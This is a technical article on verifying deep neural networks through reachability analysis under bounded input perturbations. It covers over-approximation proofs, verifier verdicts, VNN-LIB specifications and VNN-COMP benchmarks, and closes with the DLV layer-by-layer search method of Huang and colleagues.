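# Reachability Analysis for Verifying Deep Neural Networks under Bounded Input Perturbation

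## Networks, bounded perturbations and reachable sets

Reachability analysis of a neural network computes every output that the trained network can produce when its input ranges over a given set. The idea comes from control engineering and program verification, where people check whether a system that starts in one of a given set of states can ever reach a forbidden one. For an image classifier, the starting set is usually a small region around one picture, such as all pictures that differ from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the forbidden outcome is a different classification. Because there are too many such pictures to test one by one, a reachability method treats the region as a single geometric shape and computes where the network maps it.

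Interest in such guarantees grew after researchers found that accurate classifiers can fail on inputs almost identical to ones they get right. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska et al., 2016) shows photographs of cars that a strong network labels correctly, next to slightly altered copies that it labels as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane or a horse. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening et al., 2018) reproduces an image of a green traffic light that a network classifies as red after a single pixel changes. Altered inputs like these are usually called adversarial examples, though they can arise without an adversary. For example, the same survey describes a driving controller that steers left instead of right when rain appears in the image.

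### What the network computes

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and passes it through a series of layers with no loops back. Each layer first applies an affine map: every neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and adds a constant, its bias. Training sets the weights and biases, and after that they stay fixed. Then a nonlinear function, the activation, acts on the sums. If aₖ₋₁ is the vector that leaves layer k−1, layer k computes

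aₖ = σ(Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where Wₖ holds the weights, bₖ the biases, σ is the activation and a₀ is the input x. The most common activation in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Without activations the whole stack would collapse into one affine map and verification would be easy. With ReLU the network is piecewise linear: the input space falls into regions, and on each region the network is affine.

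The last layer of a classifier usually has no activation function and returns one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and its margin is that score minus the highest score of any other class.

Real networks are large. Even a small one for handwritten digits, as Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues note, has over 60,000 parameters and 21,632 neurons in its first layer. The logic of verification fits in a network with two ReLU neurons, though, and this one will serve as the running example. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and

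z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

The network assigns class A when y is below a threshold t, and class B otherwise. If A has the constant score t and B has the score y, the margin of A is t − y. At the input (0, 0), both sums are zero, so y = 0 and the class is A for any positive t. At (0.5, −1), the sums are −0.5 and 1.5, so the first ReLU returns zero and y = 1.5. The thresholds 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 give quite different verification problems.

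### Distances and balls

Verification uses three distances to measure the size of a change to an input. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any one coordinate, the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. The inputs within distance ε of a given input x₀ form a ball of radius ε. In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, and the ℓ2 ball is a disk. The input set of the running example is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0).

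A perturbation radius means little unless the norm is specified. The point (1, 1) is at distance 1 from the origin in the ℓ∞ norm, about 1.41 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1. These differences grow with the number of coordinates. If each of the 784 pixels in a small digit image changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1, while the ℓ2 distance is 2.8 and the ℓ1 distance is 78.4. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are popular partly for a practical reason. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls lead to linear constraints, which are much easier to compute with.

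A classifier is locally robust at x₀ if it predicts the same class for every input in the ball. A counterexample to local robustness, also called an adversarial example, is an input in the ball that the classifier assigns to a different class than x₀.

The survey by Huang, Kroening and colleagues defines an adversarial example partly by human judgment, requiring that a person would still give the altered picture its original label. No verifier can consult a person about infinitely many pictures, so verification uses the ball instead and assumes that every picture inside it deserves the same label. The user makes that assumption when choosing ε, and the later mathematics does not test it. Local robustness also does not imply that the label is right, since a network that gives every picture in the ball the same wrong label is still robust.

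### Reachable sets, layer by layer

Local robustness is a special case of the verification problem, which Liu and colleagues write as an implication that if the input x belongs to a set X, then the output f(x) belongs to a set Y. For robustness, X is the ball and Y is the set of score vectors in which the original class ranks first. Other choices of X and Y give other properties, such as limits on a controller's commands. The unsafe region is everything outside Y.

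The reachable set of the network is the set of all f(x) for x in X. Because the network is a chain of layers, the definition can follow the chain:

R₀ = X, and Rₖ = all the values that layer k produces from points of Rₖ₋₁.

The last of these sets is the reachable set of the output, and the property holds exactly when that set lies inside Y.

The reachable sets in the running example can be computed by hand. The affine map sends the four corners of the input square to (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so the reachable set of the pair (z₁, z₂) is a diamond with those corners. The effect of the ReLUs depends on the quadrant. Where z₁ and z₂ are both positive, nothing changes, and that quarter of the diamond is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Where only one is positive, the other becomes zero and the piece flattens onto an edge of the triangle. Where neither is positive,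 every point maps to (0, 0). The reachable set after the ReLUs is therefore the triangle. The output y is the sum of the two coordinates, which ranges from 0 to 2 over the triangle.

The algebra gives the same answer. ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) is always the largest of 0, z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂, which here are 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of these exceeds 2 on the square, so y cannot either. Along the line x₂ = 0, the output is 2·ReLU(x₁), which takes every value from 0 to 2 as x₁ grows from 0 to 1. The exact range of y is therefore [0, 2].

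It follows that the class is A on the entire square at t = 3.5, with a margin of at least 1.5, and at t = 2.5, where the smallest margin is 0.5. At t = 1.5, the input (1, 0) is a counterexample, because it makes both sums equal to 1, so y = 2 and the class is B. It would remain a counterexample under the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, because it also lies in those balls of radius 1.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, turned this quadrant-by-quadrant procedure into a general method. If the input to a ReLU layer is a polyhedron (a set with flat faces), the output is a union of polyhedra. But two neurons have four combinations of signs, and n neurons have 2ⁿ, so a layer of 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵. Many combinations may be impossible for a given input set, but the number grows so fast that most methods compute a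 larger, simpler set instead of the exact one.

### The argument from a larger set

An over-approximation is a set that contains the whole reachable set and perhaps more. A verifier can build it layer by layer, starting with a set S₀ that contains X. At each layer k, it picks a simple shape Sₖ, such as a box, that contains everything the layer can produce from Sₖ₋₁. If Sₖ₋₁ contains Rₖ₋₁, then Sₖ contains Rₖ, so by induction the last set contains every output the network can reach. The excess accumulates because each Sₖ must also contain what layer k produces from the unreachable points in Sₖ₋₁.

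The same method also works over time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, applies it to a machine controlled by a network. It bounds every state the machine can be in after one time step, then uses these bounds as the input for the next step, and repeats this to cover a longer period. According to the tutorial, the exact set of reachable states is generally intractable to compute in this setting.

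The proof that a larger set is good enough is short:

1. The computed set S contains every output that the network can produce from an allowed input.
2. S contains no unsafe output.
3. Therefore no allowed input leads to an unsafe output.

*Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) states this as a lemma with a one-line proof. The harder work is establishing the premises. Premise 1 covers infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot establish it. It depends on a mathematical proof about the method, which the method's designers give once for every network it can handle, and on the program matching that proof. Premise 2 concerns one explicit shape, and a computer checks it for each new problem. Suppose a method establishes that y lies in [0, 3] in the running example. That interval is wider than the true range, but at t =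 3.5 it contains no unsafe value, so class A is proved for the whole square.

If the threshold is lowered to 2.5, the interval [0, 3] contains unsafe values, those from 2.5 up, but the interval alone does not show whether any input produces one. The hand calculation shows that none does, so the overlap is entirely slack. At t = 1.5 the same interval also overlaps the unsafe region, and there some input does produce an unsafe output. An over-approximation that touches the unsafe region therefore proves neither that the network is safe nor that it is unsafe. Many verifiers condense the comparison into one number that expresses how well the over-approximated output meets the specification. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this number the verifier's assessment. For a classifier, a natural choice is a lower bound on the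 margin. Here that bound is 0.5 at t = 3.5, which proves the network safe. At t = 2.5 it is −0.5, which means only that the verifier has not found a proof.

How much an over-approximation can prove therefore depends on how tight it is. The set of all real numbers is always a valid over-approximation, since it contains every possible range of y, but it cannot prove class A for any threshold.

### Verdicts, and the difference from an attack

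A verifier returns one of three verdicts on a property: "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if the property is true whenever the verdict is "holds". It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) applies both terms to computed sets, calling a set sound if it contains every reachable output and complete if it contains only reachable outputs, so only the exact reachable set is both.

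In the teaching code of Liu and colleagues, a reachability solver returns "violated" whenever the computed set extends outside Y, even if the set is an over-approximation. They explain that this verdict can be false, and they class such solvers as incomplete. Under the stricter convention, when the set extends outside Y, a verifier returns "violated" only if it can produce a counterexample and "unknown" otherwise. A verifier that has only the interval [0, 3] must therefore return "unknown" for both t = 2.5 and t = 1.5.

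The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) enforces the stricter reading. Under the rules in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Often nobody knows the true answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that shows it, and the organisers run the network on that input themselves. In 2026 they also stopped tolerating inputs that lie slightly outside the permitted region. Under the old rule, one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for violating it with an input just outside the region.

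"Given enough time" is also a major qualification. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, describe it as complete for ReLU networks in this sense (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). But every competition problem has a time limit, and a complete verifier that runs out of time gives no answer.

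An attack instead searches for a counterexample by trying individual inputs, at random or with some guidance. Any counterexample it finds is conclusive, because anyone can run the network on that input and check, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, however long it ran. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call this kind of search falsification and describe it as effective at finding bugs but unable to provide guarantees.

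In the running example, random search can miss every counterexample even though the network is unsafe. At t = 1.5, counterexamples fill 9/64 of the square, about 14 per cent, and a few dozen random draws will almost certainly find one. At t = 1.99, the network is still unsafe, but counterexamples fill only about 0.25 per cent of the square, and a hundred random draws miss all of them with probability 0.78. A smarter search would do better in two dimensions, but it is harder to be confident of that in 784, and a failed search would still not prove the network safe.

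Many verifiers begin with an attack, because a successful one takes little computation. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, did this in the 2025 competition, as its developers explain in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. It first ran the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. If none of them was a counterexample, it computed a coarse over-approximation of the reachable set, then a tighter one, and finally the exact set where that was feasible, stopping once it had a proof or ran out of time.

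## Properties that can be specified and checked

The specification of a verification problem consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Most verifiers read the specification in a text format, VNN-LIB, and the network from a separate file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models.

### Describing the failure

A VNN-LIB file describes the failure, not the behaviour that the user wants. For the running example at t = 2.5, a file in version 1.0 of the format comes down to three lines:

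```
(assert (and (>= X0 -1.0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X1 -1.0) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y0 2.5))
```

Variables beginning with X are inputs and those beginning with Y are outputs, both numbered from zero, and each operator comes before the terms it compares. Values that satisfy all three lines would give a counterexample, meaning an input inside the square whose output is too high. A solver either finds such values and returns "satisfiable", or shows that none exist and returns "unsatisfiable". Here y never exceeds 2, so the result is "unsatisfiable", which proves that the network assigns class A to the whole square. With 1.5 in place of 2.5, the input (1, 0) is a counterexample.

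To verify that every allowed input gives a safe output, a solver can search for an allowed input that gives an unsafe output. It can then treat all the conditions as constraints on one unknown input. If these constraints are unsatisfiable, the property holds.

With more than two classes, the negation also turns an "and" into an "or". Take a classifier with two inputs and three classes that assigns class 0 to the input (0.5, 0.5). It is locally robust there at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 if class 0 outscores both class 1 and class 2 throughout the ball. It fails if class 1 or class 2 catches up anywhere:

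```
(assert (and (>= X0 0.4) (<= X0 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= X1 0.4) (<= X1 0.6)))
(assert (or (>= Y1 Y0) (>= Y2 Y0)))
```

A tie counts as a failure here, so the file encodes the requirement that the margin stay above zero. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition requires robustness to be encoded as this same disjunction. For a classifier with 200 classes, the last line has 199 alternatives. A verifier can check them one at a time, but it can certify robustness only if all 199 are unsatisfiable.

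### Rules for a single run

The simplest properties limit the output. Collins Aerospace supplied VNN-COMP with networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a window of sensor readings. One kind of property sets a range for each reading and requires the estimate to fall within an expected range.

The rules for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, are older and more specific. Its 45 networks each have five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score, whereas an ordinary classifier chooses the class with the highest. Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks when they published the verifier Reluplex in 2017. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and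 flying towards the aircraft. The table lists its conditions beside the full input ranges, which MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, gives in its documentation.

| Input | Full range | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to the intruder from own heading (radians) | −π to π | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading relative to own heading (radians) | −π to π | 3.10 to π |
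| Own speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 960 to 1,200 |

Whenever all five conditions hold, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This rule is reasonable because the two aircraft close the gap in under a second at these speeds. A counterexample is an input in this box for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four. Expressing this condition takes four comparisons joined by "and".

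This rule doesn't require choosing a test input and a radius, because each of the five numbers has a physical meaning. MathWorks notes that the networks in the competition's repository require shifted and rescaled inputs and outputs, so the 1,500 feet appears in the file as a different number. An error in that conversion would produce a valid proof about the wrong region of airspace.

Even here, the format limits which properties people check. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) works on the tables of advice that the networks approximate, and adds an eleventh property whose condition relates the two aircraft's speeds. Because a box limits each input separately, it cannot express such a condition. The check has the same negated form as before, confirming that no state meets the condition and gets advice other than "clear of conflict" from the table.

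Object detection needs a longer output condition. The detector in one VNN-COMP benchmark divides a 52 × 52 image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in all, each with a position, a confidence and class scores. The property holds if, under every allowed perturbation, at least one box still identifies the original object with confidence above a set threshold. This is a fairly weak form of robustness because it allows any number of new false detections.

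When a property cannot be written in VNN-LIB, benchmark designers sometimes move part of it into the network. Arjomandbigdeli and Bak, whose benchmark Ladner and colleagues include, wanted to check that the output of a controller for taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear formula in its inputs. VNN-LIB did not let them compare the output with the formula directly, so they added connections that carry the inputs through to the output and a final layer that evaluates the formula. A benchmark on electricity grids needed sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so its designers added a second part to the network that calculates how much each physical constraint is violated. The specification then only has to limit those amounts.

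### Rules that relate several runs or several networks

Some requirements compare two runs. Monotonicity, for example, requires that the output never fall when one input rises and the others stay fixed. Databases use networks to estimate how many records a search will return, and the estimate should not fall when the search becomes broader. In the running example, y is monotone in x₁ but not in x₂, since raising x₂ from −1 to 0 with x₁ = 0 lowers y from 1 to 0. Neither output is wrong by itself, so no condition on a single run can express the fault.

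Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumes one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs, researchers merged two copies of the network into a larger one. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that a solver then cannot share bounds between the copies, and that the file it verifies is no longer the file that people deploy. Version 2.0, whose release Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced that December, allows several networks in one specification. A file for monotonicity in x₂ could look like this:

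```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= V[1] 1.0)))
(assert (== X[0] V[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] V[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line marks g as a second run of f, so a solver can reuse the bounds for f. The file is satisfiable because X = (0, −1) and V = (0, 0) give outputs of 1 and 0. The word `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network uses rounded ones. Many solvers already did this implicitly, and Roy and colleagues wanted the specification's author to accept that risk openly.

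A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, declares a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a version retrained or converted to lower-precision numbers. A specification can require the old and new networks to give nearly the same output on every input in a region. VNN-COMP 2026 included 50 problems on monotonic ACAS Xu networks and 50 on isomorphic ones, all available only in version 2.0. The organisers published their report before receiving written descriptions of these benchmarks, so the following rules are only illustrations. A monotonicity rule might require that the score for "clear of conflict" never get worse as the intruder's distance grows with all other inputs fixed. An isomorphism rule might limit how far a retrained network's five scores can differ from the original's.

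Version 2.0 also supports conditions on hidden layers and networks with several inputs and outputs, such as one that takes a picture together with data about it. It adds a written grammar; Roy and colleagues report that without one, developers had built incompatible variants of version 1.0. Accounts differ on version 1.0's arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues write that it lacked linear arithmetic, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as before. ONNX still has no formal definition of what its network files compute, so version 2.0 lists what any network format must supply and defines the meaning of a specification relative to that.

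Global robustness is another relation between two runs. It requires any two inputs in the domain within some distance δ of each other to receive the same class, whereas local robustness fixes one of the inputs. Almost no useful classifier meets this requirement, because the class must change somewhere on a straight line from an input of class A to one of class B, and inputs on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together. Workable definitions either limit how much the scores can change or exempt inputs near a boundary. In the running example, changing each coordinate by at most 0.1 changes y by at most 0.2 anywhere in the square, so every input with a margin above 0.2 keeps its class.

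Current work on images takes an intermediate approach. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) considers pairs of inputs that both lie in an ℓ∞ ball around a seed image, with a separate limit on the distance between them. On two standard image sets, the ball radii range from 2/256 to 12/256 and the distance limits from 1/256 to 3/256. For small colour photographs and traffic signs, the time limit doubles with each step up in the allowed distance because the subproblems take much longer to solve. These properties still cover only neighbourhoods of chosen images, whereas ACAS Xu has only five inputs, which allows a domain taken from the system's whole operating range.

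However, a global rule need not compare two runs. A VNN-COMP benchmark on control systems requires safety conditions to hold at every state, not just near sampled ones. This is a realistic aim because the systems have only two to six state variables.

### Changes other than norm balls

Rain or a tilted camera changes many pixels of an image in a coordinated way, so a ball around the original image describes the result poorly. One remedy is to put a second network in front of the classifier. The developers of the verifier Marabou did this for shear, a slanting distortion, on handwritten digits. Their generative model takes an original digit and a short list of numbers describing the distortion, and produces the distorted digit. The specification fixes the original digit and places a ball around the numbers describing the distortion. The combined network has 792 inputs, but 784 of them encode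 the fixed digit, so only eight vary. The verifier can treat the combined network as an ordinary network with an ordinary input region.

The certificate covers only the images that the generative model can produce. If the model reproduces shear inaccurately, the certificate does not guarantee that the classifier is robust to real shear.

Camera motion can be specified more directly. For the MetaRoom benchmark, researchers used a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate the image from each camera position in a small range, then recorded the lowest and highest value of every pixel over that range. As the camera moves along one axis, its images form a curve in a 5,376-dimensional space, and the verifier receives a box around that curve. If the box contains the whole curve, a certificate for the box covers the movement. But the box can also contain images that no camera position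 produces, and a counterexample might be one of these, just as an over-approximation can touch the unsafe region when the network is safe. The movements are also tiny, and Ladner and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples.

Text is harder because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. The safeNLP benchmark instead uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences. Casadio and colleagues started from two datasets, one of questions about whether the speaker is a robot and one of medical queries. They altered characters and words, and had a language model rephrase whole sentences, in ways meant to preserve the meaning. For each sentence, they took the smallest box containing the embeddings of all its variants. The property to verify is that a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, assigns every point in that 30-dimensional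 box to the right class. The benchmark has 1,080 such problems.

### Where the region and the meaning part ways

Local robustness assumes that every input in a region deserves the same label, and it is easy to find image regions that violate this assumption. Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At ℓ∞ radius 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, so no classifier can be both correct and robust at a 3 and at an 8. In the ℓ2 norm, brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.12 moves the image a distance of about 3.4, which adds a light haze but leaves the digit the same. Turning ten black pixels white moves it only about 3.2, but may close the top of a 4 and make it a 9.

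If altering a picture of a 4 changes its correct label, a network that still returns 4 is wrong, and a robustness certificate at that radius guarantees this error. Such inputs are called invariance-based adversarial examples. Their correct label changes but the prediction does not, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. No verifier can flag them, because an unchanged prediction satisfies the robustness property it checks. The usual protection is to keep the radius small. VNN-COMP's image benchmarks mostly use values between 1/255 and 15/255, where few people would see a different object.

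A small ℓ∞ radius, though, excludes many changes that a person would barely notice. Shifting a white digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels along its edge white, so the ℓ∞ distance can be close to 1, the largest possible. A slight rotation can do the same. A certificate at radius 8/255 covers neither change, and raising the radius would not help, because a ball large enough to contain the shifted digit would also contain nearly every other image. Rotations need a separate specification that treats the angle as the input and bounds its range.

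Almost none of the points in a safeNLP box are embeddings of sentences, because a box contains infinitely many points and there are only finitely many sentences of any given length. A proof is still valid, since it covers the real sentences along with the other points, but a counterexample may not correspond to anything a person could type. A box can also miss a paraphrase that the researchers didn't generate, or contain a sentence with a different meaning whose embedding lies between those of the generated variants. In the latter case, the specification requires the network to misclassify that sentence.

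### The objection to norm balls

Many critics conclude that norm balls don't describe real threats. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of the original, and can put a sticker on the sign, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Accidental changes can also exceed the limit, as with the driving controller that steered the wrong way in rain. The problem extends beyond images to the electricity-grid benchmark, whose designers concede that its load perturbations do not exactly match physical laws.

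Defenders of norm balls respond that robustness within a small ball is a minimum standard. If a network's prediction changes when no pixel value changes by more than 1/255, the network has a defect, regardless of what attackers do. This is a good reason to take counterexamples seriously but a much weaker reason to rely on certificates, because passing this test does not show how the network handles stickers or rain.

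The objection also has less force when the inputs are measurements. Collins Aerospace varies the sensor readings for its component-life networks by 5 to 40 per cent, and a range around a reading is a natural way to describe an inaccurate sensor. Balls and boxes are also useful for building more realistic regions. The shear benchmark puts a ball around a description of the distortion, and MetaRoom puts a box around the effects of a camera movement, so progress on simple regions carries over to these cases. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also defined safety without requiring a norm ball. The critics are right that pixel balls are a poor model of an attacker, but this is a reason to use better input regions and does not affect the method of proof.

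### Requirements without a formula

Better input regions do not help when nobody can write the output condition. For example, specifying that a network "classifies as a human would" would require a formula that gives the human label for every picture in the region, and that formula could replace the classifier.

A specification can use a second network to evaluate the output of the first. In a VNN-COMP benchmark on image generation, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a discriminator estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. A proof therefore establishes that the two networks agree. If both make the same error about distance, the proof can succeed even though the vehicle is in the wrong place.

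People usually verify a condition they can write down, which is narrower than what they want to ensure. The ten ACAS Xu properties concern single pieces of advice, while the aim is to prevent collisions, which also depends on how the pilots and aircraft respond. European legislation cited for the safeNLP benchmark requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, but the benchmark can only check whether a classifier recognises variants of the question of whether the user is talking to a machine. Whether the chatbot then replies truthfully and clearly is not a condition on the classifier's 30 inputs, and no one has a formula for it.

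## Layer-by-layer search: the method of Huang and colleagues

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues presented *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, in 2017. They had no formula for human judgment, so they relied on the user to supply an image and a region around it in which a person would give every image the same label. Their tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), then searches the region for an image that the network classifies differently.

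DLV tests a finite grid of points in the region instead of enclosing the reachable set. It then does the same with corresponding points in the first hidden layer, the second, and so on. This search proves the region safe only if the points between those tested are also safe, and most of the paper's theory covers when one may assume that.

### Manipulations and ladders

Let aₖ(x) be the output of layer k on the input x, and let the region ηₖ be a set of possible layer-k outputs around aₖ(x). The network N is safe on ηₖ if its remaining layers assign every point in ηₖ to the same class as x. The paper calls this general safety and writes it as N, ηₖ ⊨ x. When k = 0 and the region is a ball of radius ε, general safety is the same as local robustness.

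A manipulation is a rule that moves a point of layer k to another point of the same layer. Huang and colleagues had scratches, bad camera angles and weather in mind, but the manipulations in DLV only raise or lower each chosen coordinate by a fixed span, or leave it unchanged. Each manipulation defines a box with the old and new points at opposite corners.

The set of manipulations available at a point is valid if the point lies strictly inside the union of their boxes, so that the search can leave the point in every direction. Four diagonal steps are enough in two dimensions, but n dimensions require 2ⁿ, because each box covers only one combination of increases and decreases in the coordinates.

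A ladder is a sequence of points that starts at aₖ(x), applies one valid manipulation after another, and ends when the next one would leave the region. The method needs a set of ladders with two properties:

- The set is complete if, at every point of every ladder, some ladder continues with each of the valid manipulations. The ladders then form a tree.
- The set is covering if the boxes along the ladders fill the whole region.

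If the class never changes between neighbouring points on any ladder, the region has what the paper calls 0-variation. The network is then safe with respect to the manipulations, written N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x, where Δₖ is the set of manipulations in layer k. This notion of safety covers only the finitely many points on the ladders.

### When tested points speak for a region

Theorem 1 states that general safety implies safety with respect to any manipulations: if N, ηₖ ⊨ x, then N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x. This holds because ladders stay inside the region. A class change on a ladder therefore proves that the region is unsafe.

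Theorem 2 gives the converse when the manipulations in Δₖ are minimal, so that N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ ⊨ x. A manipulation is minimal if no split into two smaller ones gives an intermediate point whose class differs from that of both ends. In the running example with threshold t = 0.5, the step from (0, 1) to (0, −1) is not minimal. Both ends have y = 1 and class B, but the halfway point (0, 0) has y = 0 and class A. A search that checked only the ends would miss this change.

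If the manipulations are minimal and the two ends of a box have the same class, every point in the box has that class. The boxes cover the region, so if the ends of all the boxes have the same class, the whole region does too.

For digital images, a search that changes pixels in steps of one level would meet the condition. Each pixel has only 256 possible levels, so the search would leave no image out, but it would have too many images to check. If each of the 784 pixels of a digit can stay the same, rise by one level or fall by one level, there are about 10³⁷⁴ combinations. Huang and colleagues call exploration in unit steps "exhaustive, albeit impractical".

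### Carrying the search into deeper layers

DLV therefore uses coarser steps and tries to make up for them in the hidden layers. Huang and colleagues expected this to help because networks are thought to transform images gradually until a linear classifier can separate the classes. Two conditions link each layer to the one before.

The condition on regions uses a function ψₖ that maps points of layer k back to layer k−1. The region in layer k, mapped back, must cover the region in layer k−1:

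ηₖ₋₁ ⊆ ψₖ(ηₖ).

If ψₖ is the exact inverse of layer k, meaning that ψₖ(ηₖ) is the set of all points that the layer sends into ηₖ, then the layer sends all of ηₖ₋₁ into ηₖ. General safety on ηₖ then implies general safety on ηₖ₋₁, and repeating the argument for each earlier layer extends it to η₀.

The manipulations must satisfy a condition called refinement by layer. Suppose a manipulation in layer k−1 moves a point u to a point v, and layer k maps u to u′ and v to v′. The manipulation is refinable if some sequence of valid manipulations in layer k leads from u′ exactly to v′. Δₖ is a refinement by layer if every valid manipulation at every point of ηₖ₋₁ is refinable.

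Theorem 3 then states that N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ ⊨ x. If u and v had different classes, the class would change somewhere along the sequence in layer k, and the search in that layer would find the change. A deeper layer therefore gives a stricter test, and a "safe" result there cannot contradict a misclassification correctly found in an earlier layer.

However, Theorem 3 only connects one finite set of points to another. To get from tested points to a statement about every image in η₀, the argument needs Theorem 2 in at least one layer:

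1. The search finds no class change in layer k, so N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x.
2. The manipulations in Δₖ are minimal, so N, ηₖ ⊨ x.
3. The regions cover one another back to the input, so N, η₀ ⊨ x.

The region ηₖ contains everything that layer k produces from ηₖ₋₁, as in an over-approximation. But DLV uses the regions only to determine where to search, and its verdict depends on the points it searches. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, warns that a search over discrete inputs can miss a violation.

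### The algorithm and the solver

Algorithm 1 starts at a layer that the user picks, which may be the input or a hidden layer, and repeats three steps, which Huang and colleagues give as follows:

1. Choose a region ηₖ. After the starting layer, it must satisfy the covering condition.
2. Choose a set of manipulations Δₖ. After the starting layer, it must be a refinement by layer of the previous set.
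3. Check whether N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x. If so, report that the network is safe at x with respect to ηₖ and Δₖ, and continue to layer k+1. If not, report an adversarial example.

The search ends when it finds a counterexample or has processed the output layer.

DLV can itself choose which neurons to change. In the starting layer, it selects the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average, up to a number set by the user, on the assumption that changing these is most likely to change the class. For each selected neuron, it then selects one neuron in the next layer. This is the neuron furthest from that layer's average among those that receive the selected neuron's value. Huang and colleagues also tried choosing neurons by their derivatives, which worked less well.

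DLV checks the logical conditions with Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether formulas about real numbers and other objects have a solution. It encodes the refinement condition as a formula of the form "for every point and every manipulation in layer k−1, there exist at most h manipulations in layer k that reproduce it", and adjusts h and the spans until the formula is satisfiable.

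In practice, exact reproduction required spans so small that the search took too much computation. DLV therefore uses an approximation. The end point of the manipulation only has to lie inside the box between two neighbouring points of the sequence, and those points can be no further apart than a number called the precision.

A point in a hidden layer is a list of numbers, so DLV has to turn it back into an image. It works backwards one layer at a time, looking for a point in ηₖ₋₁ that layer k maps to the given one, then a point in ηₖ₋₂, and so on to the input. Z3 solves for each point when the layer is piecewise linear, and DLV applies the inverse function directly when the activation is a sigmoid. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, has no unique inverse, so DLV keeps the original values in the block and replaces only the largest.

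If the solver finds an image, DLV runs the network on it to obtain the class. Several images may lead to the same hidden point, but they all have the same class because the later layers receive the same numbers. If the solver finds none, no image in the region produces the point, so DLV discards it and reports only actual images as counterexamples.

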